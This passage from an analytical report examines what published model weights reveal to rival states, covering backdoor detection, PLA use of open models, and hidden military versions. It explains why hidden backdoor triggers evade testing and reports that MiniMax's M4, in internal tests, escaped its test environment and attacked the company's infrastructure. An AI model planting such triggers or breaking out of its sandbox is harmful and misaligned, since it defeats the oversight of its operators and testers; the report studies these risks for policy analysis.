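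Success by the modified model shows that the skill is within reach. After a failure, another team with better data might still succeed, and the Japanese institute warns against concluding that a model lacks an ability because one set of conditions didn't reveal it. Even success can be hard to interpret. If an American laboratory fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro and restores the exploit-writing that Moonshot deliberately weakened, it may have recovered what the model could originally do or taught it something new, because the result depends on American training data as well as Chinese engineering.

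### What the inside of a model shows

Published weights reveal a model's exact size and design, but much less about how the developer made it. For example, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active weight for each fragment of training text. A Chinese analyst can see that Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion weights at a time, so each fragment took about 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations. If Amazon trained it on 10 trillion fragments, the total is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and if it used 40 trillion, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵. The analyst can't tell from the weights which total is right, and neither includes failed experiments. An analyst estimating how many chips a rival has would want a much narrower range.

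Training data are just as hard to determine. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that the model's weak scores in hacking and mathematics might be a sign of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, but other explanations also fit the scores. Whether a company depends on distillation matters to a rival, because a company that does may struggle to get ahead of the models it copies, while one that doesn't may be about to overtake the more capable models.

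Researchers can also study what a model is computing. They feed it text, record its internal activity and train a simple classifier to recognise, say, when the model treats a request as a test. They can then suppress the activity the classifier identifies and see whether the output changes. This work requires scarce specialists, and its conclusions are the least certain of any method here. For example, a classifier may find nothing because it was trained to detect the wrong pattern.

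### Planted behaviours and the version used at home

The hardest thing to find would be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure software for everyone except one defence contractor. American officials have charged NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, formerly CAISI, with assessing rivals' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The centre's GLM-5.2 report covers tests of refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking, but no search for backdoors.

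Ordinary testing is badly suited to that search. If the trigger is a random string of six lower-case letters, there are about 309 million possibilities. A tester who tried a million of them would have roughly a 1 in 300 chance of hitting the right one, and would still have to notice that the answer was odd. With ten letters, the chance falls to about 1 in 141 million. Researchers who have the weights can also look for suspicious internal patterns, which customers of a closed model can't do, but finding none would not prove that the model has no trigger.

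CAISI's work on Kimi K2 Thinking shows how easily a test can miss behaviour that nobody has tried to hide. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and about 7 per cent when it asked in English. A tester who worked only in English would have badly underestimated this agreement, which is more likely to result from Chinese content rules than from sabotage. Chinese agencies face the same problem when they test Ergo or Google's Gemma. If either side did find a backdoor, the weights wouldn't show whether it came from the developer, an intelligence service or somebody who had tampered with the training data.

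A rival also can't be sure that the published version has all the abilities of the versions kept private. In August 2026 Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing it and offer its most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Anthropic does something similar in America, where vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos, a version of Fable without the cybersecurity safeguards. These are sensible precautions against criminals, but they also mean that a foreign agency studying the public GLM-5.3 doesn't know what Z.ai's verified users have. The agency could compare the public weights with Z.ai's ordinary online service, but it would learn nothing about the restricted one, let alone about any unpublished Chinese model.

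### Can the two states check open models without trusting each other?

In June 2026 Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made the most optimistic case for what published weights allow. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, they argue that "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed" because researchers anywhere can inspect and evaluate an open-weight model and check whether it complies with a standard. They add that both governments want open models to thrive and that both would suffer if an open model caused a disaster. They conclude that open models are an unusually practical place for the two states to begin cooperating, perhaps through a technical working group.

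A rival can easily get hold of published weights. Hugging Face is banned in China, yet models from Chinese companies account for 41 per cent of its downloads, and weights also cross borders easily by other routes. Testing them doesn't require anyone to let foreign inspectors into a data centre or fit monitoring devices to a rival's chips, but it does take powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, and American export controls make such chips harder for Chinese testers to get.

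Published weights give a rival stronger evidence of a model's failures than of its safety. If an American tester finds a prompt that makes a Chinese model break a rule, the tester can publish the prompt, and Chinese scientists can try it on their own copy instead of taking the tester's word. A pass shows only that the model behaved well on the tests that somebody thought to run.

Results from secret tests are harder for the other side to check. CAISI's private benchmark exposed weaknesses in DeepSeek V4 Pro that the public ones missed, but Chinese scientists can't repeat a test they haven't seen, and publishing it would let developers train for it. Each government can run its own secret tests on the same weights for its own use, which it couldn't do if the other side kept the model closed. But it would still struggle to persuade the other side to accept unfavorable results. Loke and Casper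 themselves warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards against their rivals, and Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek show how easily that could happen.

A check also needs a standard, and the two states haven't agreed on one. Which models pass would depend heavily on its wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, so it would do fairly well under a rule against helping people who state a criminal purpose. It would fail a rule against building exploits, because it never refused to build one. A rule that safeguards must survive modification could exclude every strong open model on the market, including American ones.

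The most serious weakness is that researchers can inspect the weights only after release, when it is too late to recall the model, though finding a violation might change the company's next one. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation, and therefore some of the trust that Loke and Casper hoped to do without. Kimi K3 suggests a partial solution. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. This gave AISI and CAISI time to publish a warning while the weights were still private, though the result they published was fairly reassuring.

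### American agencies can see more than Chinese ones

The argument also depends on both sides publishing the weights of their best models, and the best American models are closed. CAISI can examine the weights of the strongest models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but its Chinese counterparts can examine only those of weaker American models such as Ergo, Muse Spark Open and gpt-oss.

Chinese officials can query closed American models where the developers allow it, and they can read published scores. But the developers can log their queries, the public safeguards stay on, and the access may not last. China AI Dispatch's *The Daily Driver* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone rather than check its customers' citizenship. Much of the best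 public evidence about frontier American models comes from CAISI. It tested Mythos Preview with some of the model's safeguards disabled and published the scores beside those of GLM-5.2, but Beijing can't rerun the Mythos Preview tests.

This affects the two governments' confidence differently. American officials can test published Chinese models to establish a minimum for Chinese capability, so they have less reason to arm against a model that doesn't exist. That doesn't make them any more trusting. *Red Lines* (2026), a June report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and concludes that Chinese AI poses "a serious and growing threat". Nine months earlier, Lutnick had concluded from weaker Chinese models that the United States was dominant. Better information made American estimates more accurate, but those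 estimates became more worrying as the Chinese models improved.

Beijing is less certain about American models than Washington is about Chinese ones. It knows roughly how the best American models score, but it can't test them for backdoors, fine-tune them to find their limits or confirm that their safeguards work. A cautious Chinese planner will assume their capabilities are near the top of the plausible range. Washington could reduce this uncertainty a little by letting Chinese scientists test a closed model under supervision, but American agencies would lose nothing by refusing, since they already have the Chinese weights.

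## How have the American and Chinese militaries used open models?

American officials can download and test Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can't learn from this whether the PLA uses it, or for what. Most public evidence about the PLA's use of language models comes from research papers, patent applications, purchase notices and suppliers' advertising. These sources show Chinese institutes and units trying the models in many kinds of work, but rarely show how well the models perform or whether anyone relies on them. The clearest case of the American military using a language model, from Iran in 2026, involves a closed model.

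### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a model for gathering and analysing military intelligence. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body. They fine-tuned Llama 13B, an early Meta model with 13 billion weights, to answer military questions and to analyse public material such as news reports and social media (open-source intelligence).

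Reuters reported on the paper on 1 November 2024. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), published the same day, described how the researchers had tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama 13B. When they asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

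These measures are a poor guide to accuracy. On the simplest version of ROUGE, an answer that repeats nine of the ten words in the reference answer scores 0.9, even if the missing word is "not". A model fine-tuned on military texts would probably score better just by picking up their vocabulary.

The claim of reaching roughly 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance was made about Vicuna, though it is sometimes applied to ChatBIT. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on some military questions, but that doesn't show it is nearly as good as GPT-4. Cheung's only evidence of ChatBIT's quality is the AMS researchers' own comparison.

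Cheung nevertheless found the project alarming, arguing that China was using Llama to improve its defence capabilities and that Meta's ban on military use was a "paper tiger". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was less alarmed by ChatBIT. Its commentary describes Llama 13B as "not particularly powerful" and points out that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled a much larger Llama model on most benchmarks. The think tank was more worried that Meta might later publish far more dangerous models.

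The less alarming interpretation fits the evidence better, because adapting a model of this size takes little money or skill. This is especially true with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Cheung considers crucial to the Chinese work on Llama. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. For example, one of Llama 13B's weight matrices has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it with two matrices of 5,120 by 8, which together have about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3 per cent as many.

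ChatBIT therefore shows that PLA researchers could download and adapt an American model, but not that any unit used the result. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the model "deployed", but the researchers claimed only that it was ready for use. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, notes that the ChatBIT paper also describes current language models as too prone to inventing facts for direct use in open-source intelligence.

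Cheung is right, though, that Meta had no practical way to enforce its licence against a Chinese military institute that already had the weights.

### Papers and patents

Other Chinese researchers tried Llama in tasks closer to combat. A team at AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar in a simulation. The language model chose the overall settings, and smaller programs that had learned by trial and error made rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the simulation's reward score by about 25 to 31 per cent. A real radar crew would change its tactics in response, so the gain may not carry over to combat.

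By 2025 many of these researchers had turned to DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published that October, summarises their papers, some of which make doubtful technical claims. According to one paper, DeepSeek is about an eighth of GPT-4's size and small enough to run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights. Even at one byte per weight, each model would need about 671 gigabytes of fast memory, so only DeepSeek's much smaller derivatives could plausibly fit on a drone. The survey also cites researchers at an army artillery academy who reject R1 as too big for small vehicles and prefer the "more compact" V3, although the two models are the same size.

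The artillery researchers also complained, more usefully, that V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other defence institutes objected that tests had used too few samples to support firm conclusions. These criticisms suggest that at least some PLA researchers are testing the models seriously and are unhappy with the results.

Officials sometimes say outright that a model is in use. In May 2025, a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. His team works in a design office, not a fighting unit.

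Patent applications give more detail about what the military would like to build. Haver found several that apply language models to intelligence:

| Filed | Applicant | Proposed use | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AMS War Research Institute | Turn online news of political and economic events into data for strategic analysis | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | AMS Systems Engineering Institute | Summarise open-source intelligence | GPT-4, Claude, Llama, ChatGLM, Qwen-VL and others |
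| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Process satellite imagery | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
| October 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China | Support every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
| December 2024 | AMS information research centre | Write Chinese briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

The ordnance academy, which belongs to the state arms maker Norinco, has the most ambitious plan, for which it received a patent in May 2025. Its engineers would collect five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human agents, and turn them into nine datasets. Military specialists would check the examples used to fine-tune ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. When an officer asked a question, the system would also draw on a separate store of recent intelligence.

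A patent applicant has to explain an invention but doesn't have to show that anyone has adopted it. Haver concludes that the PLA is probably serious about testing the technology, and patents can't support a much stronger conclusion. The inventors may not even have used the models named in an application. For instance, the defence university repeatedly put OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver couldn't tell whether it had used any OpenAI product.

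The PLA can also learn from American models that it can't download. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had used distillation to copy skills from closed American models into small, specialised ones that run on local machines. The researchers then hold the weights of the small models, even though OpenAI and Anthropic never released the weights of the large ones.

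### Tenders and suppliers

A purchase notice, or tender, is better evidence than a patent because the military unit has a task in mind and expects to pay for it. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, mostly from late 2023 onwards. Only three were likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work, and one of those was for a system to give early warning of infectious disease. Another fifteen were plausible, but the documents were too vague to confirm them.

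References to DeepSeek in these records increased quickly after the company released R1 in January 2025. Haver counted over 150 references by late May, including repeated references to the same documents. Jamestown found dozens of separate documents over six months. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, but couldn't verify all the tenders in Jamestown's collection.

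These counts are small compared with the PLA's total purchasing. Its procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so a few dozen amount to about one in 100,000. The share doesn't measure how important the models are, since most notices presumably concern ordinary supplies, and a unit can download a free model without issuing a tender.

The content of the tenders is more informative. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe several tenders from the thousands of PLA documents they have analysed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published others, which the news agency IANS summarised in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

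| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run on a military office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
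| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |

Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and produce propaganda, but much of the work was clerical, such as writing medical records.

The request for sixteen chips is a rare indication of scale. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so two H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, can hold it. Sixteen are enough to fine-tune the model or serve many users at once, but far too few to train a frontier model. The laboratory evidently planned to build on other people's work, some of it probably American, because DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight reasoning model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on R1's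 answers.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", but the documents they cite are mostly requests, and they acknowledge that such records don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The House committees didn't identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They cite a cyber-range notice dated 10 July that uses the same phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", as the March 2025 request, so the two may belong to one project that could be counted twice.

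A signed contract doesn't guarantee a working system. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, won one of the biggest PLA contracts in Jamestown's survey of DeepSeek suppliers. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

Chinese suppliers come closest to claiming that the military has received their models. The software company TRS suggested in its 2024 annual report that the PLA's National Defense University and several defence departments were customers for its open-source intelligence model, and it later added DeepSeek R1 to the underlying system. DataExa, a competitor, claims that its Tianji model serves more than 70 military tasks. In *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, chinatechnosphere reports that DataExa also launched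 MilClaw, a military version of the popular agent software OpenClaw, in March 2026. Haver warns that such firms have an incentive to exaggerate. TRS's entire open-source intelligence business earned only 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) in 2024, which doesn't suggest a large effect on Chinese military intelligence.

### Why armed forces want the weights

The PLA has three practical reasons to prefer models whose weights it can hold, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis published by Jamestown in August. A military with the weights can run the model without an internet connection, fine-tune and test it on classified data, and keep using it if the supplier withdraws.

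The tenders support the first reason. In a request issued in May, the PLA wanted DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work on an internal network without internet access, so that staff could use them to develop software and agents. A model that needed to contact its developer would be useless on such a network or in a unit whose communications the enemy had jammed.

The ordnance academy's patent illustrates the second. The academy's engineers could hardly send reports from human agents to a commercial company's servers, let alone an American company's. With ChatGLM's weights, they can train the model inside a secure building.

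The third reason became more pressing in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang argue that a domestic closed model would keep data in the country and allow oversight, but its owner could still cut off the service. The PLA might not worry much about a Chinese company refusing to serve it, given Beijing's power over Chinese firms, but it could still lose access if the company went bankrupt or discontinued the model.

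Closed models can also run fully offline, although Cheung and Wang suggest that this requires possession of the weights. A developer can install a closed model on a customer's isolated network and keep legal and technical control of it. The customer gets secrecy and a local service but depends on the developer for repairs, new versions and permission to make changes. The United States has relied heavily on this kind of arrangement.

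### The American military's choice between open and closed

Meta's licence initially barred the American military from using Llama as well. Meta made an exception for the US military and its contractors in early November 2024, days after the reports on ChatBIT. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that American forces got permission at least five months after PLA researchers had begun using the model without permission. Also in November, the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for military planning and intelligence work. Scale AI's announcement is no better evidence of how well Defense Llama performs than the AMS paper is for ChatBIT, its Chinese counterpart.

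*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the fullest case for open models in American defence procurement. CSIS points out that the armed forces already depend on open-source software. Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux, and AI-powered F-16s use Kubernetes, an open tool for managing software. CSIS then makes four arguments for adding open models.

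First, training a large model is so expensive that a few companies could end up controlling the market and charging the Pentagon high prices. Open models would give smaller contractors something to build on and strengthen the government's position when it negotiates with closed developers.

CSIS puts more weight on maintenance. A model may need retuning as conditions change, for example when an adversary introduces new equipment. Only the original developer can retune a model with closed weights, whereas other contractors can bid to retune one with open weights. To avoid a similar problem with helicopters, the US Army turned down the lower bid for a programme worth nearly $70 billion, even though it would have saved $3.6 billion, because the bidder hadn't offered complete access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

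The other two arguments concern security and specialisation. The Pentagon could run an open model on its own infrastructure without certifying an outside developer, and more researchers could look for faults in the weights. The Pentagon could also adapt open models to jobs that large companies neglect. CSIS gives the example of searching military documents by meaning, a task in which open models largely led.

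CSIS calls all this evidence preliminary and asks for figures on cost. Open models also pose a military risk, because an enemy can download the same weights, practise against them and look for inputs that make the model fail. An enemy can't do this with a closed model unless someone steals the weights. Fine-tuning changes an open model, but some of those inputs may still work. According to Jamestown, some PLA analysts have the same fear about DeepSeek.

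The United States has used closed models for some of its most sensitive work. In November 2024 Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that Claude would run in an Amazon cloud environment accredited for secret data. *Red Lines* cites reports that by 2026 Claude had assisted with targeting in Iran, where American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of fighting. Because those reports concern operations, they are stronger evidence of military use than anything in the Chinese tenders. They don't show how much Claude contributed, how often it was wrong or how carefully officers checked its output.

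By late 2026, choosing between open and closed models had become harder for American buyers. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. IANS reported that their chairmen also wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Amazon partly filled the gap when it released Ergo eleven days after the committees' report, but Ergo is still well behind both Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models.

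A Pentagon office that wants model weights it can keep and modify has to accept a model about six months behind the best closed one. That lag may not matter for translating documents or searching files, where cost and control are more important, but it could matter a great deal for finding software flaws or planning a complicated operation. PLA buyers face less of a dilemma because the best open-weight model is Chinese and they are unlikely to get an official contract for Claude or GPT-6.

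### How much outsiders can see

The public record shows more about what the PLA wants than what it has. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024, which are evidence of what the PLA wanted. CSET's summary of the study recommends continued monitoring to catch "early signs of operational deployment". *Red Lines*, which takes a much darker view of Chinese AI than most of the works here, describes the PLA as experimenting and accepts that unclassified sources can't fully establish whether the models are ready for military use.

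The House committees reported that people associated with a cyber-intelligence bureau of the PLA had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They could have been arranging access to an unreleased model, buying technical support for GLM or attending a sales demonstration. The report has a classified annex, so members of Congress may know more than the public.

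The people who collected this material were arguing for policies, McFaul and Bresnick for tighter controls on chips and the committee chairmen for restrictions on Chinese models. They therefore had a reason to emphasise requests for cyberattack tools over requests for medical records. That doesn't make the documents false, and both groups admit important limits. The Chinese defence ministry and DeepSeek didn't respond when Reuters asked about military use.

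Chinese analysts study the American military in much the same way. Haver describes a May 2024 article by an AMS researcher on how the Pentagon was exploring generative AI, including a 2023 project to collect and analyse open-source intelligence. Another Chinese paper considered how American forces might use such models to support "decapitation" strikes against enemy leaders. A PLA researcher can learn from American tenders and announcements which capabilities the Pentagon is pursuing, but not how a closed model performs after fine-tuning on secret data. American researchers have the same problem with a Chinese unit's private copy of DeepSeek, even though they can download the original.

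## Can a state publish strong models and hide a stronger military one?

A government could let its companies publish excellent models for years while its armed forces secretly used better ones. This would be a much bigger secret than a military unit's private copy of DeepSeek, and the published weights would look the same whether or not the better models existed. How much this should worry a rival depends on how hard such a programme would be to hide.

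### The argument for concealment

The argument that publication tells a rival little about military programmes has three premises:

- Publication is voluntary. No treaty obliges a Chinese or American developer to release anything, and a developer that does publish chooses which model to release, when, and with which skills.
- A developer can publish one model and keep another. Weights are a file, and releasing one file doesn't use up or expose the next.
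- Much of a model's military value comes from private data, tools and links to other systems, which nobody has a reason to publish.

If all three are true, no published model, however good, can rule out a better secret one.

Competition for users puts some pressure on Chinese developers to publish their best models, since a company that publishes only its second-best may lose users to a competitor that publishes its best. If Moonshot was hiding a general model much stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was giving up a lot of business. A government could still order a company to hold a model back, and could compensate it for the loss.

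Developers can publish one model and keep another private, as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba all do. There is also good evidence that a separate model would have military value. In March 2026 The Decoder described a Pentagon plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until then, the models could process classified documents but couldn't be trained on them. Training changes a model's weights, so the military would have a different model from the one the public uses.

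But the argument shows only that concealment is possible. A secret kept well enough is consistent with any evidence, so officials also need to know how likely it is. The likelihood depends on the kind of hidden model they fear. The most ambitious option is for a state to secretly train a frontier model from scratch. Its military could instead use a model that a company has built but not released, or privately adapt a published one, as PLA researchers did with Llama.

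### MiniMax M4 and the models American companies keep back

The Shanghai company MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion weights, in early December 2026. MiniMax places it at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. The company did not release the weights at launch. According to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), it planned to publish them some weeks later.

MiniMax has a stronger version of its M4 model than the one it intends to publish. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported on 8 December for the state-run Global Times that the company had restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public release and would provide them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research ...". In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes, found serious unknown flaws in widely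 used software, and combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) calls the unrestricted version a "cyber edition".

MiniMax also has a model that it doesn't plan to publish. In November, MiniMax described using an "internal-only research model" to attack encryption schemes, most of them old candidates for American standards. Against one, LOCKER, the model shrank a calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds. CoinLab reports that the attack code is public, so outsiders can confirm the attacks work, but they can't test the model for anything else.

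M4 therefore shows that a Chinese developer can publish one version of a model and reserve a stronger one with skills a military would want. It isn't evidence of a military programme. Neither report names the institutions that will get the full version. The PLA's Academy of Military Science is a domestic research institution, so an American analyst can't rule it out, but a university laboratory that repairs software would qualify equally well. MiniMax also announced the restriction itself, which would be unusual if it intended to deceive. A rival now knows that the public and private versions differ, but not by how much.

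Moonshot's precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro should worry a rival less than MiniMax's with M4. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). If it did this throughout training, a more dangerous Kimi K3.1 Pro may never have existed, whereas MiniMax has a full version of M4 that it could hand over. A foreign agency with only the public weights would struggle to tell which method a company had used.

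Beijing has at least as much reason to wonder about unreleased American models. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic published four papers on encryption on 30 November 2026. The papers present results that an internal Claude model had found, including a new attack. Chinese scientists can check the mathematics but can't test the model.

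They also know that the American military gets different versions of commercial models. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for models on the military's unclassified systems. Fortune (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon had specialised versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work. Much of that work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. As with M4, a rival can learn from the announcements that a private version exists but can't be sure what it can do.

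### How much a release should change a rival's mind

An example with invented numbers shows why publication can be real but weak evidence. In this example, a state is honest if it has no secret military model much stronger than its published ones, and concealing if it has one. An official starts out thinking that the rival is equally likely to be either. Suppose 80 per cent of honest states would allow their companies to publish strong models, and so would 70 per cent of concealing ones.

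Out of 100 honest states and 100 concealing ones, 80 honest and 70 concealing states would then allow publication. An official who sees a release knows that the rival is one of those 150, so the chance that it is honest is 80/150, or 0.53. Suppose inspectors then visit all 150, and that 90 per cent of the honest states pass and 10 per cent of the concealing ones do. That makes 72 honest and 7 concealing states, so the chance that a state that passes is honest is 72/79, or 0.91.

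| Evidence so far | Honest states that produce it | Concealing states that produce it | Belief that the rival is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| Strong models published | 80% | 70% | 0.53 |
| Inspection passed as well | 90% | 10% | 0.91 |

In the arming game described earlier, a peaceful government needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would show restraint before its own restraint was worth the risk. The official is well below that threshold after the release and far above it after the inspection. This comparison assumes, as a simplification, that an honest state would also show restraint. The inspection alone would have raised the official's belief to 0.90. After a release, even a poor inspection that half of concealing states would pass would raise it to 0.67, just enough to justify restraint.

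Repeated releases don't help much either, because they aren't independent evidence. Six would pass the threshold if they were, but a government that has found a way to hide its military model behind one release can do the same with the next five.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 70 per cent of concealing states would allow publication. If only 40 per cent would, a single release would raise the belief to two thirds. People who find open models reassuring may therefore think that a hostile government would rather keep its companies' best technology at home. M4 weakens that view because it shows a way to publish a model while withholding its most dangerous part.

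### Why a secret frontier model would be hard to hide

The best reply to the concealment argument is that training a frontier model takes too many chips, too much electricity and too many specialists to escape notice. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to the industry's "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and estimates that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. He adds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of civilian equipment under export controls for its nuclear uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

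The arithmetic supports Belfield's argument. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in proposed rules, would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest run could be 2,000 times bigger and use as much power as a city of a million people.

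Few people know how to manage such a training run, and rivals know who many of them are. If a dozen of the best researchers at Moonshot or Google stopped publishing and stopped changing jobs, their colleagues would notice. A government could avoid that by having them do the secret work inside their existing companies, but then more people would know about the work.

A state looking for a hidden programme can combine several methods:

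| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting, which compares a country's chips with the work its companies declare | A large group of chips with no declared use | Small jobs, uncounted chips, and secret work under a civilian label |
| Satellite images and power data | New data centres, their cooling equipment and their likely electricity use | What the chips are calculating, and for whom |
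| Chip tracking, through serial numbers and records of each sale | Registered chips that have gone missing | Smuggled chips, and chips made outside the scheme |
| Intelligence from spies, intercepted messages and defectors | The purpose of a site and the plans of its managers | Anything the sources haven't seen |
| On-site checks | The hardware, the logs and what the staff say | Undeclared sites, and copies of weights kept elsewhere |

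Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without anyone's permission. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took Colossus 2 ten days would take Horinger about 20 weeks. To train a secret frontier model there, Beijing would have to use one of China's largest data centres for months while Chinese companies were short of chips.

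That should reassure Washington somewhat about a secret programme as large as the biggest American ones. But an estimate of capacity doesn't show what the chips are doing. If a company at Horinger trained a civilian model for 15 weeks and a military one for five, the building would look the same from above.

Chip tracking also has a growing gap, because a registry of Nvidia exports wouldn't cover Chinese chips. MiniMax reports that M4 makes full use of Huawei's 950DT and another Chinese-designed chip. An international registry would need Beijing to report Huawei's production honestly or let somebody check it.

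Belfield acknowledges that his argument would weaken if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computation or across many sites. A dozen ordinary-looking data centres would attract less attention than one large enough to be a power station's largest customer.

### Fine-tuning and use need little compute

All these methods work best against a secret frontier model trained from scratch. They work much less well when a military uses a company's unreleased model, because the company's ordinary business explains the chips and electricity. They hardly work against a published model that a military has adapted in private.

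Suppose a Chinese institute fine-tuned M4 on a billion tokens of military text, roughly the contents of 7,500 long books. M4 uses 66 billion weights at a time, so at the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, this would take 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/250,000 of a 10²⁶-operation training run. The institute would need about 128 H100s to hold the whole model, and at the same efficiency they would finish in about two hours. Real projects are slower and need many attempts, but a hundred attempts at that speed would take little more than a week. Neither satellite images nor electricity use would reveal 128 chips in a large office building.

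Teaching a model a difficult skill takes more than that. MiniMax used 20 per cent as much compute for M4's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, as it did for pre-training. It trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. If the specialists shared that compute equally, each used about 0.7 per cent of the pre-training total. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations, a thousand H100s could train one such specialist in three weeks. A commercial data centre could easily fit that in between other jobs.

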